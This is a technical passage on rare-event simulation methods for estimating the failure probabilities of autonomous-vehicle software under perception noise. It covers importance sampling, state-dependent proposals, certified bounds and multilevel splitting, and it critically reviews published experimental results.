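4. Refit the proposal to the kept runs, counting each by its importance weight.
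5. Repeat from step 2 until every kept run is a failure.
6. Draw a final batch from the finished proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

The refit in step 4 picks the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal, as estimated from the sample. For a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, the new mean is the weighted mean of the kept runs.

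In the braking example, the first round starts from a mean of 0. The worst 10 per cent of runs have errors above 1.28 m, and their average, 1.75 m, becomes the new mean. With large batches, the next rounds move the mean to 3.3 m, 4.8 m and finally 5.19 m. The last proposal needs about 570 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent, about the same as the proposal centred on 5 m. The early rounds contain no crashes, so the method depends on a margin that measures how close each safe run came to a crash.

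In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues ran an early large driving test of the method, using random traffic instead of sensor noise. Each run had about 500 random values, including 404 weights of the neural network that drove the surrounding cars. For their lidar-based driving software, they simulated 5,000 runs in each of 100 rounds and, in the setting they preferred, kept the worst 1 per cent. They also limited how far the proposal could move from p, because ratios of probabilities over so many values are numerically unstable. Under the learned proposal, the surrounding vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove about 20 per cent faster.

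The reported speedup over Monte Carlo sampling is 2 to 20 times. It is based on how many dangerous events each method finds in the same number of runs, excluding the runs spent on learning. For the lidar-based software, learning took 500,000 runs and the final estimate another 100,000. Compared with 100,000 Monte Carlo runs, the standard error fell by a factor of at most 2.1 across four definitions of danger. Using all 600,000 runs for Monte Carlo sampling would have reduced it by a factor of 2.4 for all four.

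The method did better with camera-based software. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and the standard error fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.9 for three of the four definitions. The events in these tests had probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in 500, which Monte Carlo sampling can still handle. Importance sampling helps more when failures are rarer.

### Long chains of errors

Sensor noise adds new random values at every time step, which makes it hard to fit one distribution to the whole noise trajectory. A normal distribution over two position errors at each of 100 steps has 200 means and 20,100 variances and covariances. A common shortcut is to use the same proposal at every step, whatever the traffic situation, but this fails when a crash requires many misses in a row.

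Suppose, for example, that the earlier detector, which misses 1 per cent of its images independently, processes 100 images in a run, and the car crashes only if the detector misses the last 20. This again has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If a tester uses a proposal that misses 95 per cent of all images, the car crashes in 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of the runs. But a typical crash also includes misses in about 76 of the 80 earlier images, where they make no difference, and each of these multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.95. The estimate therefore depends on the few crashes with the fewest unnecessary misses. It would be roughly 10⁻¹⁷⁰ with a few hundred runs and still only about 10⁻¹⁵³ with a million.

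A state-dependent proposal avoids this by choosing the distribution of each disturbance according to the current situation. Here it would follow p for the first 80 images and sample a miss with probability 0.95 for each of the last 20. The car crashes just as often, but the first 80 images no longer affect the weight, so every crash has the same weight, (0.01/0.95)²⁰. About 180 runs are then enough to estimate the crash probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ with a relative error of 10 per cent.

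If sₜ is the situation at step t and xₜ the disturbance, the weight of a whole run is the product over all steps of

p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ).

Delecki and colleagues show that no other terms appear in this product because the probabilities that describe how vehicles move and how the software reacts are the same under both distributions, so they cancel. The tester can therefore use the method without knowing these probabilities, and can train one small neural network to supply q for every step.

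### The braking test of Innes and Ramamoorthy

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied a state-dependent proposal to their braking scenario. It is a neural network with two layers of 32 units that takes only the distance between the cars as input and outputs the chance of detection. They first trained it to imitate their perception error model, then improved it in ten rounds of 100 runs each with a version of the cross-entropy method. They used 100 more runs for the estimate.

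They had to change the refit because the weights vary so much between runs that one run can outweigh all the others. During training, they raise each weight to the power 0.1. This reduces a 10⁴⁰-fold difference between two weights to a 10⁴-fold one, so the proposal can be fitted to both runs. The final estimate uses the true weights.

At long distances, the finished proposal detected the car ahead about as often as the original model, between 98 and 99.9 per cent of the time. It lowered the detection rate only as the cars came close enough for a miss to matter. For comparison, Innes and Ramamoorthy tested Monte Carlo sampling and a naive proposal with a 50 per cent chance of detecting the car at every step. They repeated each test ten times.

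| Method | Failing runs | Estimated failure probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 10,000 runs | 0 | 0 | – |
| Naive proposal, 100 runs | 77% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive proposal, 1,000 runs | 75% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| State-dependent proposal, 100 runs | 52% | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The naive proposal produces failures more often than the state-dependent proposal, but on average those failures are about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the perception error model. With 100 runs, its estimate is about 33 orders of magnitude too low if the state-dependent estimate is roughly right, yet its standard error is only 18 per cent of the estimate. Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 raised the estimate by a factor of 18,000, which is the clearest sign that it is unreliable.

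The state-dependent estimate is rough. Its standard error is 76 per cent of its value even after ten repetitions, so a single repetition could easily be several times too high or too low. The estimate can't be checked against a true value, because Monte Carlo sampling cannot estimate probabilities this low. It also leaves out persistent misses, which could make the real probability far higher.

Innes and Ramamoorthy repeated the test with their two other safety margins. The averaged margin gave an estimate of 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the smooth margin gave 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. Given the standard errors, these agree with the 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ from the classical margin. The proposals differed more after three rounds than after ten, so the choice of margin probably matters most when testers can run only a few rounds. The smooth margin had by far the smallest standard error, 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, but also the lowest estimate,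 so it may be the most precise of the three or it may have missed some of the ways to crash.

### Tests against a known answer

Delecki and colleagues (2024) checked their state-dependent method on four systems whose failures are common enough to count by direct simulation. They ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations of each system to establish its failure probability, which was between 2 and 7 in 100,000. They then gave each method they were comparing 50,000 runs and repeated this ten times.

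Unlike the cross-entropy method, their method keeps a set of noise trajectories and, in each round, replaces some of them with new draws from the proposal. It always accepts a new trajectory if its weight is higher than the old one's. Otherwise, it accepts the new trajectory with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. Over time, the set comes to resemble the failures that occur under p, and the method refits the proposal to it. Since almost no early draws fail, the method replaces the sharp line between safe and failing runs with a smooth curve, so that a near miss counts for more than an uneventful run.

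One of the systems is a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration and errors in the position and speed that the car perceives. Together they make up five values at each of 100 steps. The table gives each method's average error as a share of the true failure probability.

| System | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy, same proposal at every step | State-dependent |
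|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Pendulum kept upright by a controller | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The state-dependent method was the most accurate on all four. Its advantage was smallest for the aircraft, where errors varied so much that ten repetitions are too few to rank it firmly above the cross-entropy method. For the pendulum, its error was about as large as the uncertainty in the reference value, which was estimated from roughly 200 observed failures. These results support using state-dependent proposals for failures that occur once in tens of thousands of runs. They do not show how accurate the method is for failures that occur once in a billion runs, which are too rare for a reference value to be computed this way.

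### When the proposal misses a way to fail

The main danger of importance sampling is a low estimate with a small apparent error. Suppose a truck is close behind the car in the braking example. If the obstacle appears more than 4.5 m closer than it is, the car brakes so early that the truck hits it. This kind of crash has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 12 times that of hitting the obstacle.

A tester who knows only about the first kind draws 570 runs from the normal distribution centred on 5. The chance that any one draw falls below −4.5 is about 10⁻²¹, so no run will show a rear-end collision. The tester reports a failure probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative error of 10 per cent, when the true figure is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, but only because of draws that no tester will ever see. About once in 10²¹ draws, a rear-end collision would appear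 with a weight of at least 10¹⁵, and these results would bring the average up to the true value.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for a normal variable with failures on both sides. If the proposal covers only one side, the estimate approaches the probability of failure on that side alone, and the error computed from the runs stays small. The paper also reproduces the effect with the cross-entropy method. In a problem with two failure regions and probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴, a single normal proposal found only one region. Its estimate was about 50 per cent too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5 per cent. A mixture of two normal distributions gave accurate estimates.

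Repeating the estimate may not reveal that it misses a way of failing. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on a pendulum that can fall to the left or to the right. Over ten repetitions, the cross-entropy method with one proposal was 52 per cent too low on average, yet the repetitions differed by only about 5 per cent. A state-dependent method with a single normal proposal was 51 per cent too low. In both cases, the proposal usually covered only one direction of falling. With two state-dependent proposals, each specialised in one direction, and the average error fell to 4 per cent. This remedy needs enough proposals to cover every way of failing, and nobody knows how many there are in a new driving system.

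The driving results of O'Kelly and colleagues show a similar pattern. In seven of eight comparisons, the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the best Monte Carlo estimate. The gap is largest for the camera-based software, where the two estimates are 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. The comparisons overlap, because a run that counts as dangerous under a strict definition also counts under a looser one, and the Monte Carlo estimates are noisy too. Still, the pattern is consistent with a proposal that covers only part of the dangerous traffic.

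### Diagnostics

The effective sample size shows whether a few runs dominate the estimate. For the failure probability, it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

summed over the failing runs. If all their weights are equal, this is the number of failing runs, and if one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. In the braking example, 570 runs from the proposal centred on 5 include about 285 crashes and have an effective sample size of about 85. A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate. It would probably have exposed the naive proposal of Innes and Ramamoorthy, whose estimates depended on a few large weights. But a high value proves little, because the formula uses only the failures that the tester has seen. With the truck behind the car, the effective sample size is still 85.

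Another safeguard is to mix p into the proposal. The tester draws, say, one run in ten from p and the rest from q, and uses the weight

p(X) / [0.1 × p(X) + 0.9 × q(X)].

This weight can never exceed 10, so no failure can have a weight as huge as those of the rear-end collisions above. At worst, the relative error is that of Monte Carlo sampling with a tenth of the runs. The braking example would need only slightly more runs, about 630 instead of 570.

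Mixing in p limits the damage from a bad proposal, but it finds a missed region only as fast as Monte Carlo sampling would. Of 570 runs, 57 would come from p, and the chance that any of them contains a rear-end collision is about 1 in 5,000. Such a collision would be obvious, because its weight of 10 would raise the estimate to nearly 2 per cent. In the pendulum tests of Corso and colleagues, mixing in p did not help, probably because the runs drawn from p never failed.

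The tester also has to apply the mixture to whole runs. If p is mixed in separately at each time step, each factor of the weight is at most 10, but the product over 100 steps can reach 10¹⁰⁰. Innes and Ramamoorthy give this as their reason for flattening the weights during training instead.

### A certified upper bound

To address silent underestimation, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. This bound can be too high but, under certain conditions, is very unlikely to be too low. The central condition is that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, any set in which every disturbance is at least as large must also cause one.

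Each safe run then rules out failures in a whole region. In the braking example, a safe run with an error of 4.8 m proves that all errors from 0 to 4.8 m are safe. The tester treats every error above 4.8 m as a possible failure, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability of P(X > 4.8) = 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 2.8 times the true value. Another safe run at 4.95 m lowers the bound to 1.3 times the true value. With two disturbances, a safe run at (2, 3) rules out failures in the rectangle with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (2, 3).

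With more disturbances, the procedure has the following steps:

1. Collect runs near the edge of failure by any method, including the cross-entropy method, and label each as safe or failing.
2. Train a neural network to tell the two apart, then make it more cautious until it calls a point safe only if a safe run has cleared that point.
3. Search the region the network calls unsafe for its most likely points. Each of these dominating points is the most probable way to fail in its part of the region.
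4. Build a proposal from normal distributions centred on all the dominating points, and use it to estimate the probability of the whole unsafe region.

The last step needs no further simulation, because the network classifies each draw as a failure or not. The bound is valid even if the network is poor, though it may then be very loose.

Arief and colleagues tested the procedure on a car that follows another under the Intelligent Driver Model. The random input was 15 changes in the leading car's throttle, one every four seconds, rather than sensor noise. Monte Carlo sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The procedure gave consistent upper and lower bounds. They also found signs that a simple cross-entropy method underestimated the risk. They calculate that checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months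 for Monte Carlo sampling.

The condition is plausible for a leading car that brakes increasingly hard. Arief and colleagues plotted parts of the 15-dimensional space and found that the crash region had the required shape in those parts. The condition is harder to defend for sensor noise. A planner that treats jumps of more than 3 m as faults and ignores them violates it. Position errors can also point in either direction, so a tester would have to treat each combination of directions separately, and 200 errors have 2²⁰⁰ combinations. The search for dominating points also requires a disturbance model with light tails, such as a normal distribution.

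Upper bounds can also rank systems in the wrong order, for example when the bound is ten times too high for one detector and three times too high for another. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues therefore give up the guarantee to get closer to the true value. They use the neural network only to place the proposal distribution, and run the real system to decide which samples are failures.

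They tested this on a traffic sign classifier, adding normally distributed noise to each of the 1,024 pixels of an image. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, their estimate was within 2 per cent of the Monte Carlo value, while the upper bound was 14 times too high. Reaching a relative error of 10 per cent took about 419,000 samples with their method, 118,000 with the upper bound and 18 million with Monte Carlo sampling.

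These sample counts do not include the search for dominating points, which took 72 hours and stopped at the first 100 of a much larger number. A computer that classifies 70 images per second could get through all 18 million Monte Carlo samples in that time. The search saves time only if each sample is slow to compute, as with a driving simulation that takes 47 seconds. Stopping the search early also brings back the original danger that the proposal leaves out some of the ways to fail. For the traffic signs, Monte Carlo sampling could confirm that nothing important was missing, but that check is unavailable for the rare failures that make importance sampling necessary.

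## Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures without a proposal distribution. It divides the path to a failure into stages that are each fairly likely, estimates the probability of each stage, and multiplies these probabilities. It samples all the noise from the disturbance model p, so the runs need no importance weights.

The stages are levels of the safety margin. Let m be the smallest margin in a run, with m below zero meaning failure, and let γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γ_K = 0 be falling levels. Then

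P(m < 0) = P(m < γ₁) × P(m < γ₂ | m < γ₁) × … × P(m < γ_K | m < γ_K₋₁).

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate n runs with noise from p and record each run's smallest margin.
2. Set the first level so that, say, the worst tenth of the runs have passed it, and discard the rest.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen kept run. The copy is identical up to the moment at which the original passed the level, and continues from there with fresh noise.
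4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with lower levels until the level reaches zero.
5. Multiply the shares of runs that passed each level.

The copies start closer to failure than an ordinary run, so again about a tenth of them reach the next level.

### How many runs splitting takes

If six stages each have a conditional probability of 0.1, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. With n runs per stage, the squared relative error of one stage is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n. If the stages are independent, their squared relative errors approximately add up to 54/n. For a relative error of 10 per cent, this sum must be 0.01, so n = 5,400 and the total is 32,400 runs. Monte Carlo sampling needs 100 million runs for the same error. At the truck simulator's 47 seconds per run, the staged method would take about 18 days and Monte Carlo sampling about 150 years.

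The spacing of the levels matters less than one might expect, as long as no single stage is very unlikely.

| Conditional probability per stage | Stages | Runs per stage | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ (Monte Carlo) | 1 | 100 million | 100 million |

Testers cannot always choose the spacing between levels. With the detector that misses 1 per cent of its images independently and causes a crash if it misses the last 20, a run can pass a level each time it misses another of those images. No level fits between one miss and the next, so every stage has a probability of 0.01. The 20 stages need about 200,000 runs each, or four million in total. This is very few for a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, but the state-dependent proposal needed about 180 for the same problem. Splitting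 is slower than using a good proposal, but it doesn't require testers to find one.

### Shared histories

The calculation assumes the stages are independent, but copies of the same run share all its noise up to the point where it was copied. If most of the runs in a late stage descend from two or three runs in the first, their results will be similar, and the 5,400 runs will contain much less information than the formula implies.

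Persistent errors make this worse. Suppose one run in 10,000 starts with a badly mounted sensor, 1 per cent of those runs crash, and a run with a well-mounted sensor crashes with probability 10⁻⁹. The true failure probability is about 10⁻⁶. With 5,400 runs in the first stage, there is a 58 per cent chance that none has a badly mounted sensor. Later stages cannot correct this, because every copy keeps the sensor mounting its original started with, so the tester would report a figure near 10⁻⁹.

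The method also doesn't work if the margin stays high until just before a failure. For example, a planner might drive normally until a phantom obstacle makes it swerve into the next lane. One stage then has to cover nearly the whole distance to failure, and if that stage has a probability of 10⁻⁴, it needs about a million runs by itself.

### A lane change with perception noise

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) applies splitting to a simulated highway. A car travelling at 20 m/s has to change lanes to avoid a stationary obstacle 25 m ahead, while two slower vehicles also change lanes. Each run has 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. A perception error model, fitted to 65,500 records from a lidar detector, determines which vehicles the car detects and the errors in their measured positions and headings. A run fails if the car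 violates a traffic rule, whether or not it crashes.

The method needs the margin after every step so that it can copy a run from the moment it passed a level. Recomputing the margin from the start after each of 40 steps would take 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 evaluations. Innes and Ramamoorthy instead store intermediate results, a technique from online monitoring, so each new step needs only one evaluation. All four rules in the study must always hold, so the stored result is the smallest margin so far. This minimum can never rise, so a copied run stays past its level whatever noise follows.

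They started with 250 runs and replaced the safest 25 at each stage, so each stage had a conditional probability of 0.9. The table shows averages over repeated tests. The reference values come from 100,000 Monte Carlo runs.

| Traffic rule | Reference | Splitting | Monte Carlo, 250 runs | Adaptive importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
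| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Do not impede traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |

Splitting gave estimates within about 30 per cent of the reference for the first three rules, but its estimate for the rarest was seven times too high. The published spread for that estimate is ±1.8 × 10⁻³, about five times the estimate. Five non-negative results with this average cannot have so large a standard deviation, so the published value is probably a misprint or measures something other than standard deviation.

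The comparison with Monte Carlo sampling is also less favourable to splitting than it appears in the table, because splitting starts with 250 runs and then adds more. At 25 replacements per stage, the first three rules need between 1,100 and 1,500 additional partial runs. Even if these were only half as long as a full run on average, Monte Carlo sampling with the same total computing effort would have relative errors of roughly 35 to 70 per cent, while the published spreads for splitting are 70 to 140 per cent of its estimates. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the adaptive number of simulations complicates such comparisons, and they plan to repeat them with equal computing effort.

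The importance sampling results are more alarming, because the method missed the lane change's reference value by a factor of at least 1,000. For the rule against impeding traffic, it produced more violations as it learned, but its estimate fell, which suggests that it had concentrated on a few very unlikely ways to fail. The same method produced the tiny estimate in their 2022 braking test, which nobody could check. The braking test has fewer random inputs, so its error may be smaller, but the lane change result is a good reason to distrust that estimate.

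Splitting fails when all runs in a stage have exactly the same margin, because no level can separate the better runs from the worse and the procedure stops. For the rarest rule, this happened unacceptably often when the number of discarded runs was too low or too high.

### Two cars entering the same lane

Splitting is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, in which a set of simulated runs advances through stages and copies of the successful runs replace the others. Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, used such a method to estimate the collision risk when two self-driving cars move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. The random inputs are disturbances to the cars' motion and a reaction delay averaging 0.6 seconds. The sensors have no noise, but the method would work the same way if they did.

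One car can notice the other and turn back, but only once the two are close. Without this ability, the scenario always ends in a collision. The levels are six nested ellipses around each car, and a run passes a level when the two cars' ellipses for that level touch. The innermost ellipse encloses the car's corners and therefore extends past its sides, so two cars side by side count as colliding when they are still about 67 cm apart.

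Each stage has 100 runs. If 30 of them reach the next level, the method makes three copies of each and a fourth copy of ten chosen at random, which brings the total back to 100. Copying the runs evenly prevents one from being copied many times and another not at all, which could happen in a purely random draw. Zaker and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

| Size of the awareness zone, relative to the innermost ellipse | Splitting | Monte Carlo |
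|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The estimated collision probability falls by a factor of 350 from the first row to the last. Between those rows, the centre-to-centre distance at which side-by-side cars detect each other increases from 3.6 m to 4.0 m.

Zaker and colleagues present the zeros from Monte Carlo sampling as evidence that splitting is superior. The two methods agree where Monte Carlo sampling found collisions, but the zeros cannot be used to check the smaller splitting estimates unless the number of Monte Carlo runs is known, and the paper leaves it unclear. A result of 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ cannot come from 10,000 runs, because a single collision would give 10⁻⁴. It would fit 79 collisions in a million runs, but a million runs should have produced seven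 or eight collisions in the third row, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000. Either the number of runs differed between rows or splitting overestimated the probability in the third row.

### Changing the whole noise trajectory

Continuing a run with fresh noise works only if some noise remains to be sampled. In the braking example, the car measures the distance once, so every copy would end like its original. We can instead keep the levels but generate new runs by altering the whole noise trajectory and simulating it from the start.

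Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) do this in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*. If x is the noise of a run that has passed the current level and y is a fresh draw from the disturbance model, they form

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ.

When x and y are independent normal variables with mean zero and the same variance, x′ has that distribution too, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The method picks θ at random from the angles that keep the new run past the current level. In the braking example, if the level is an error of 3.72 m, which one run in 10,000 exceeds, and x = 4.0 and y = 0.5, those angles lie between about −16° and 30°. If each level is set so that a tenth of the runs past the previous level exceed it, this example takes seven stages and about 40,000 samples to reach a relative error of 10 per cent. The proposal centred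 on 5 m needs 570 runs for the same relative error.

For driving software, no formula gives the permitted angles, so the method has to search for them with simulations. One version assumes that the margin changes by at most a constant M per radian. If a trial at θ = 1.0 misses the level by 0.6 and M is 2, all angles between 0.7 and 1.3 must also miss it, and the search can skip them. This assumption can fail for a planner that discards sudden jumps in its readings, because its margin may change abruptly. Successive samples also resemble each other, so Scher and colleagues use only some of them, which adds simulations that the simple count leaves out.

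The largest test simulated a car merging in traffic using a lidar with 240 rays. Each run added noise to every ray at each of 200 time steps, which required 48,000 random numbers. A neural network trained by trial and error controlled the car. A run failed if the car drove below 18 m/s for too long or made too little progress, usually because of a collision. With 13,449 simulations, the method estimated a failure probability of 0.5 per cent. Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of simulations gave 0.4 ± 0.05 per cent.

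The agreement shows that a staged method can still work with 48,000 random numbers, which would make an ordinary proposal distribution very hard to fit. The test does not show that the staged method needs fewer runs. Scher and colleagues chose a common failure so that they could check the answer, and Monte Carlo sampling had already produced about 54 failures, with a relative error of 14 per cent. A single staged estimate that differs from the Monte Carlo estimate by a quarter is no evidence of greater precision, and it gives little information about failures that happen once in a million runs.

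The staged method came close with 48,000 random numbers but was less accurate on a smaller problem with 67. In this problem, a simulated plane had to land on a wire, with noise on its control surface at 67 time steps. The staged method estimated the failure probability at 0.026 per cent after 18,189 simulations, a fifth of the 0.13 ± 0.02 per cent that Monte Carlo sampling gave with 50,000. The failing noise trajectories shared a sharp negative value 0.21 seconds into the flight, so the estimate may have been too low because the failing region is narrow.

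For linear systems, Scher and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the method can be. With K stages, N independent samples per stage and no conditional probability below δ, the chance that the estimate is at least λ times the true value is at most

e^(−2δ²(ln λ)²N/K).

With ten stages, each with probability one half and 250 samples, the chance of an estimate too high by a factor of two is at most 0.25 per cent, so false alarms of that size are unlikely. The estimate for the plane was too low, an error that the formula does not cover and that matters more for safety.

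### Bridge sampling

Splitting uses sharp levels, so a run that misses one by a centimetre counts for nothing. Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaces the levels with a series of gradually changing distributions:

q_k(X) = p(X) × e^(−β_k m⁺(X)) / Z_k.

Here m⁺ is the margin of a safe run and zero for a failing one, and Z_k is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The series starts at β = 0, where q equals p and Z is 1. As β grows, safe runs become rarer. At β = 1, a run with a margin of 2 m is weighted by e⁻² ≈ 0.14, while a failing run always has a weight of 1. The failure probability is the last Z multiplied by the fraction of runs from the last distribution that fail.

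The remaining task is to estimate each Z from the one before. Bridge sampling does this with runs from both neighbouring distributions. Let r = e^(−(β_k₊₁ − β_k)m⁺) be the factor by which a run's weight changes between them. Then

Z_k₊₁/Z_k = (average of √r over runs from q_k) / (average of 1/√r over runs from q_k₊₁).

Multiplying these ratios serves the same purpose as multiplying conditional probabilities in splitting. The estimate of a ratio is precise when the two distributions overlap, so the method uses a neural network to reshape them and increase their overlap. It also moves runs towards failure by using the gradient of the margin, which shows how small changes in the noise would reduce the margin.

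Sinha and colleagues tested the method on problems that included rocket landings and a car-racing game, and found it more accurate than Monte Carlo sampling and adaptive splitting. One test problem has two separate failure regions and a known failure probability, 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ in its rarest setting. Scher and colleagues later ran their own method on this problem, reached both regions, and reported comparable accuracy for a given number of simulations. The added complexity therefore offers no clear gain on that problem, though it may on harder ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy call such methods promising for long chains of dependent states if the margin is smooth enough.

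### From probabilities to tail costs

The staged methods above can also estimate costs, although the studies report only probabilities. The failing runs at the end of splitting represent the failures that occur under p, so their average cost estimates the expected cost of a failure. Multiplying this average by the estimated failure probability gives an estimate of the expected cost per run. A tester can then add stages with higher cost thresholds to reach worse failures. In the braking example, one in 29 failures is among the worst 10⁻⁸ of all runs, so one more stage is enough to reach them.

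Kim developed a different approach, curriculum sampling, specifically for estimating value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is a form of importance sampling that starts with an easier target. For the worst 1 per cent of runs, it might first estimate the cost exceeded by the worst 10 per cent, then the cost exceeded by the worst 1 per cent (the VaR), and finally the average cost of that 1 per cent (the CVaR).

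The reason for this order is a circular dependence. The best proposal for estimating VaR draws only runs that cost at least as much as VaR, which is the unknown quantity. Using the current estimate instead is risky, because once it is too high, all further runs come from beyond the true value and push it higher still. Kim therefore replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. A run with cost c is drawn in proportion to p(X) multiplied by

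1/(1 + e^(−(c − V)/s)),

where V is the current estimate of VaR and s is larger when that estimate is less certain. Runs somewhat below V still appear and can correct it.

In a simple test with a true VaR of 20.5, Monte Carlo sampling gave 13.1 ± 7.5 after 30 samples, and one version of curriculum sampling gave 20.5 ± 0.9. But the random input in this test was itself the cost, so the cost of every sample was known before it was drawn, whereas a tester has to run a noise trajectory to learn its cost.

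The curve also barely steers sampling toward failures when they are rarer than the tail fraction. VaR is then zero, so safe runs receive a factor of one half and failing runs a factor of at most one. At best, the proposal doubles the frequency of failures relative to safe runs. The CVaR proposal excludes safe runs, but only if the method has already found where failures occur. Using a safety margin instead of the cost until failures appear would avoid this problem.

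### Tree importance sampling

For noise that acts at every time step, Kim builds a tree of the situations that a run can pass through. Each branch is a possible disturbance x in a situation s, and the tree stores an estimate Q(s, x) of how useful that branch is for reaching the tail. The next disturbance is drawn from

q(x | s) = p(x | s)Q(s, x) / Σ p(x′ | s)Q(s, x′),

with the sum over all possible disturbances x′. After each run, the method updates Q along the path that the run took.

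Suppose perception is correct with probability 0.9 and four errors have a probability of 0.025 each. If Q is 0.3 for one of the errors and 0.01 for every other outcome, the method draws that error 43 per cent of the time instead of 2.5 per cent.

Kim tested this on the 20-by-20 grid with the same disturbance probabilities. The table shows CVaR for two tail fractions, with averages and spreads over three repetitions.

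| Runs | Monte Carlo, ε = 0.1 | Tree, ε = 0.1 | Monte Carlo, ε = 0.01 | Tree, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5 ± 1.3 | 14.0 ± 2.0 | 20.8 ± 3.1 | 17.8 ± 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 14.7 ± 0.8 | 14.1 ± 0.2 | 19.9 ± 2.1 | 19.3 ± 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 14.8 ± 0.1 | 14.7 ± 0.2 | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 20.5 ± 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 14.68 ± 0.04 | 14.68 ± 0.05 | 20.66 ± 0.01 | 20.53 ± 0.09 |

The tree's estimates had a clearly smaller spread than Monte Carlo sampling's only at around 1,000 runs, and there they were too low. Kim estimated VaR and CVaR at three tail fractions. At 1,000 runs, all six tree estimates were below the values that Monte Carlo sampling reached with 100,000 runs, five of them by more than their own spread. The Monte Carlo estimates at 1,000 runs were closer to those values in every case. The grid was a poor setting for showing an advantage for the tree, because Monte Carlo sampling works well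 when nearly every run has some cost.

The results were better in Kim's driving experiment in the detailed simulator CARLA, where the tree searched over scenarios instead of sensor noise. Each scenario combined one of four traffic scenes, one of five maximum speeds and one of five braking limits, all equally likely, and each run was scored by the force of impact. After 2,000 runs, CVaR for the worst 1 per cent was 50,855 ± 1,756 with the tree and 50,865 ± 5,552 with Monte Carlo sampling. Monte Carlo sampling would need about ten times as many runs to match the tree's spread, though both spreads are rough estimates from only three repetitions.

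This search space has only 100 combinations, so 2,000 runs would have been enough to try each one 20 times. If a combination always produced the same cost, the worst 1 per cent would be a single combination. A full search becomes impractical once weather and other conditions multiply the possibilities. In the 2022 talk on the Stanford framework, Moss reported a preliminary result from such a setting, a camera-based driving system in CARLA, where choosing scenarios with the tree brought only a "small benefit" in how quickly the risk estimates settled.

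### What each method needs

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the simulator allows and on what the tester knows about the noise.

| Method | Simulator | Disturbance model | Margin or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by continuing runs | Must save a run and resume it | Drawing samples is enough | A margin for unfinished runs that falls gradually |
| Staged sampling of whole trajectories | Must accept a chosen noise trajectory | Known distribution that does not depend on the traffic situation | A margin that changes continuously with the noise |
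| Neural bridge sampling | Must accept a chosen noise trajectory | Known density | A smooth margin with a usable gradient |
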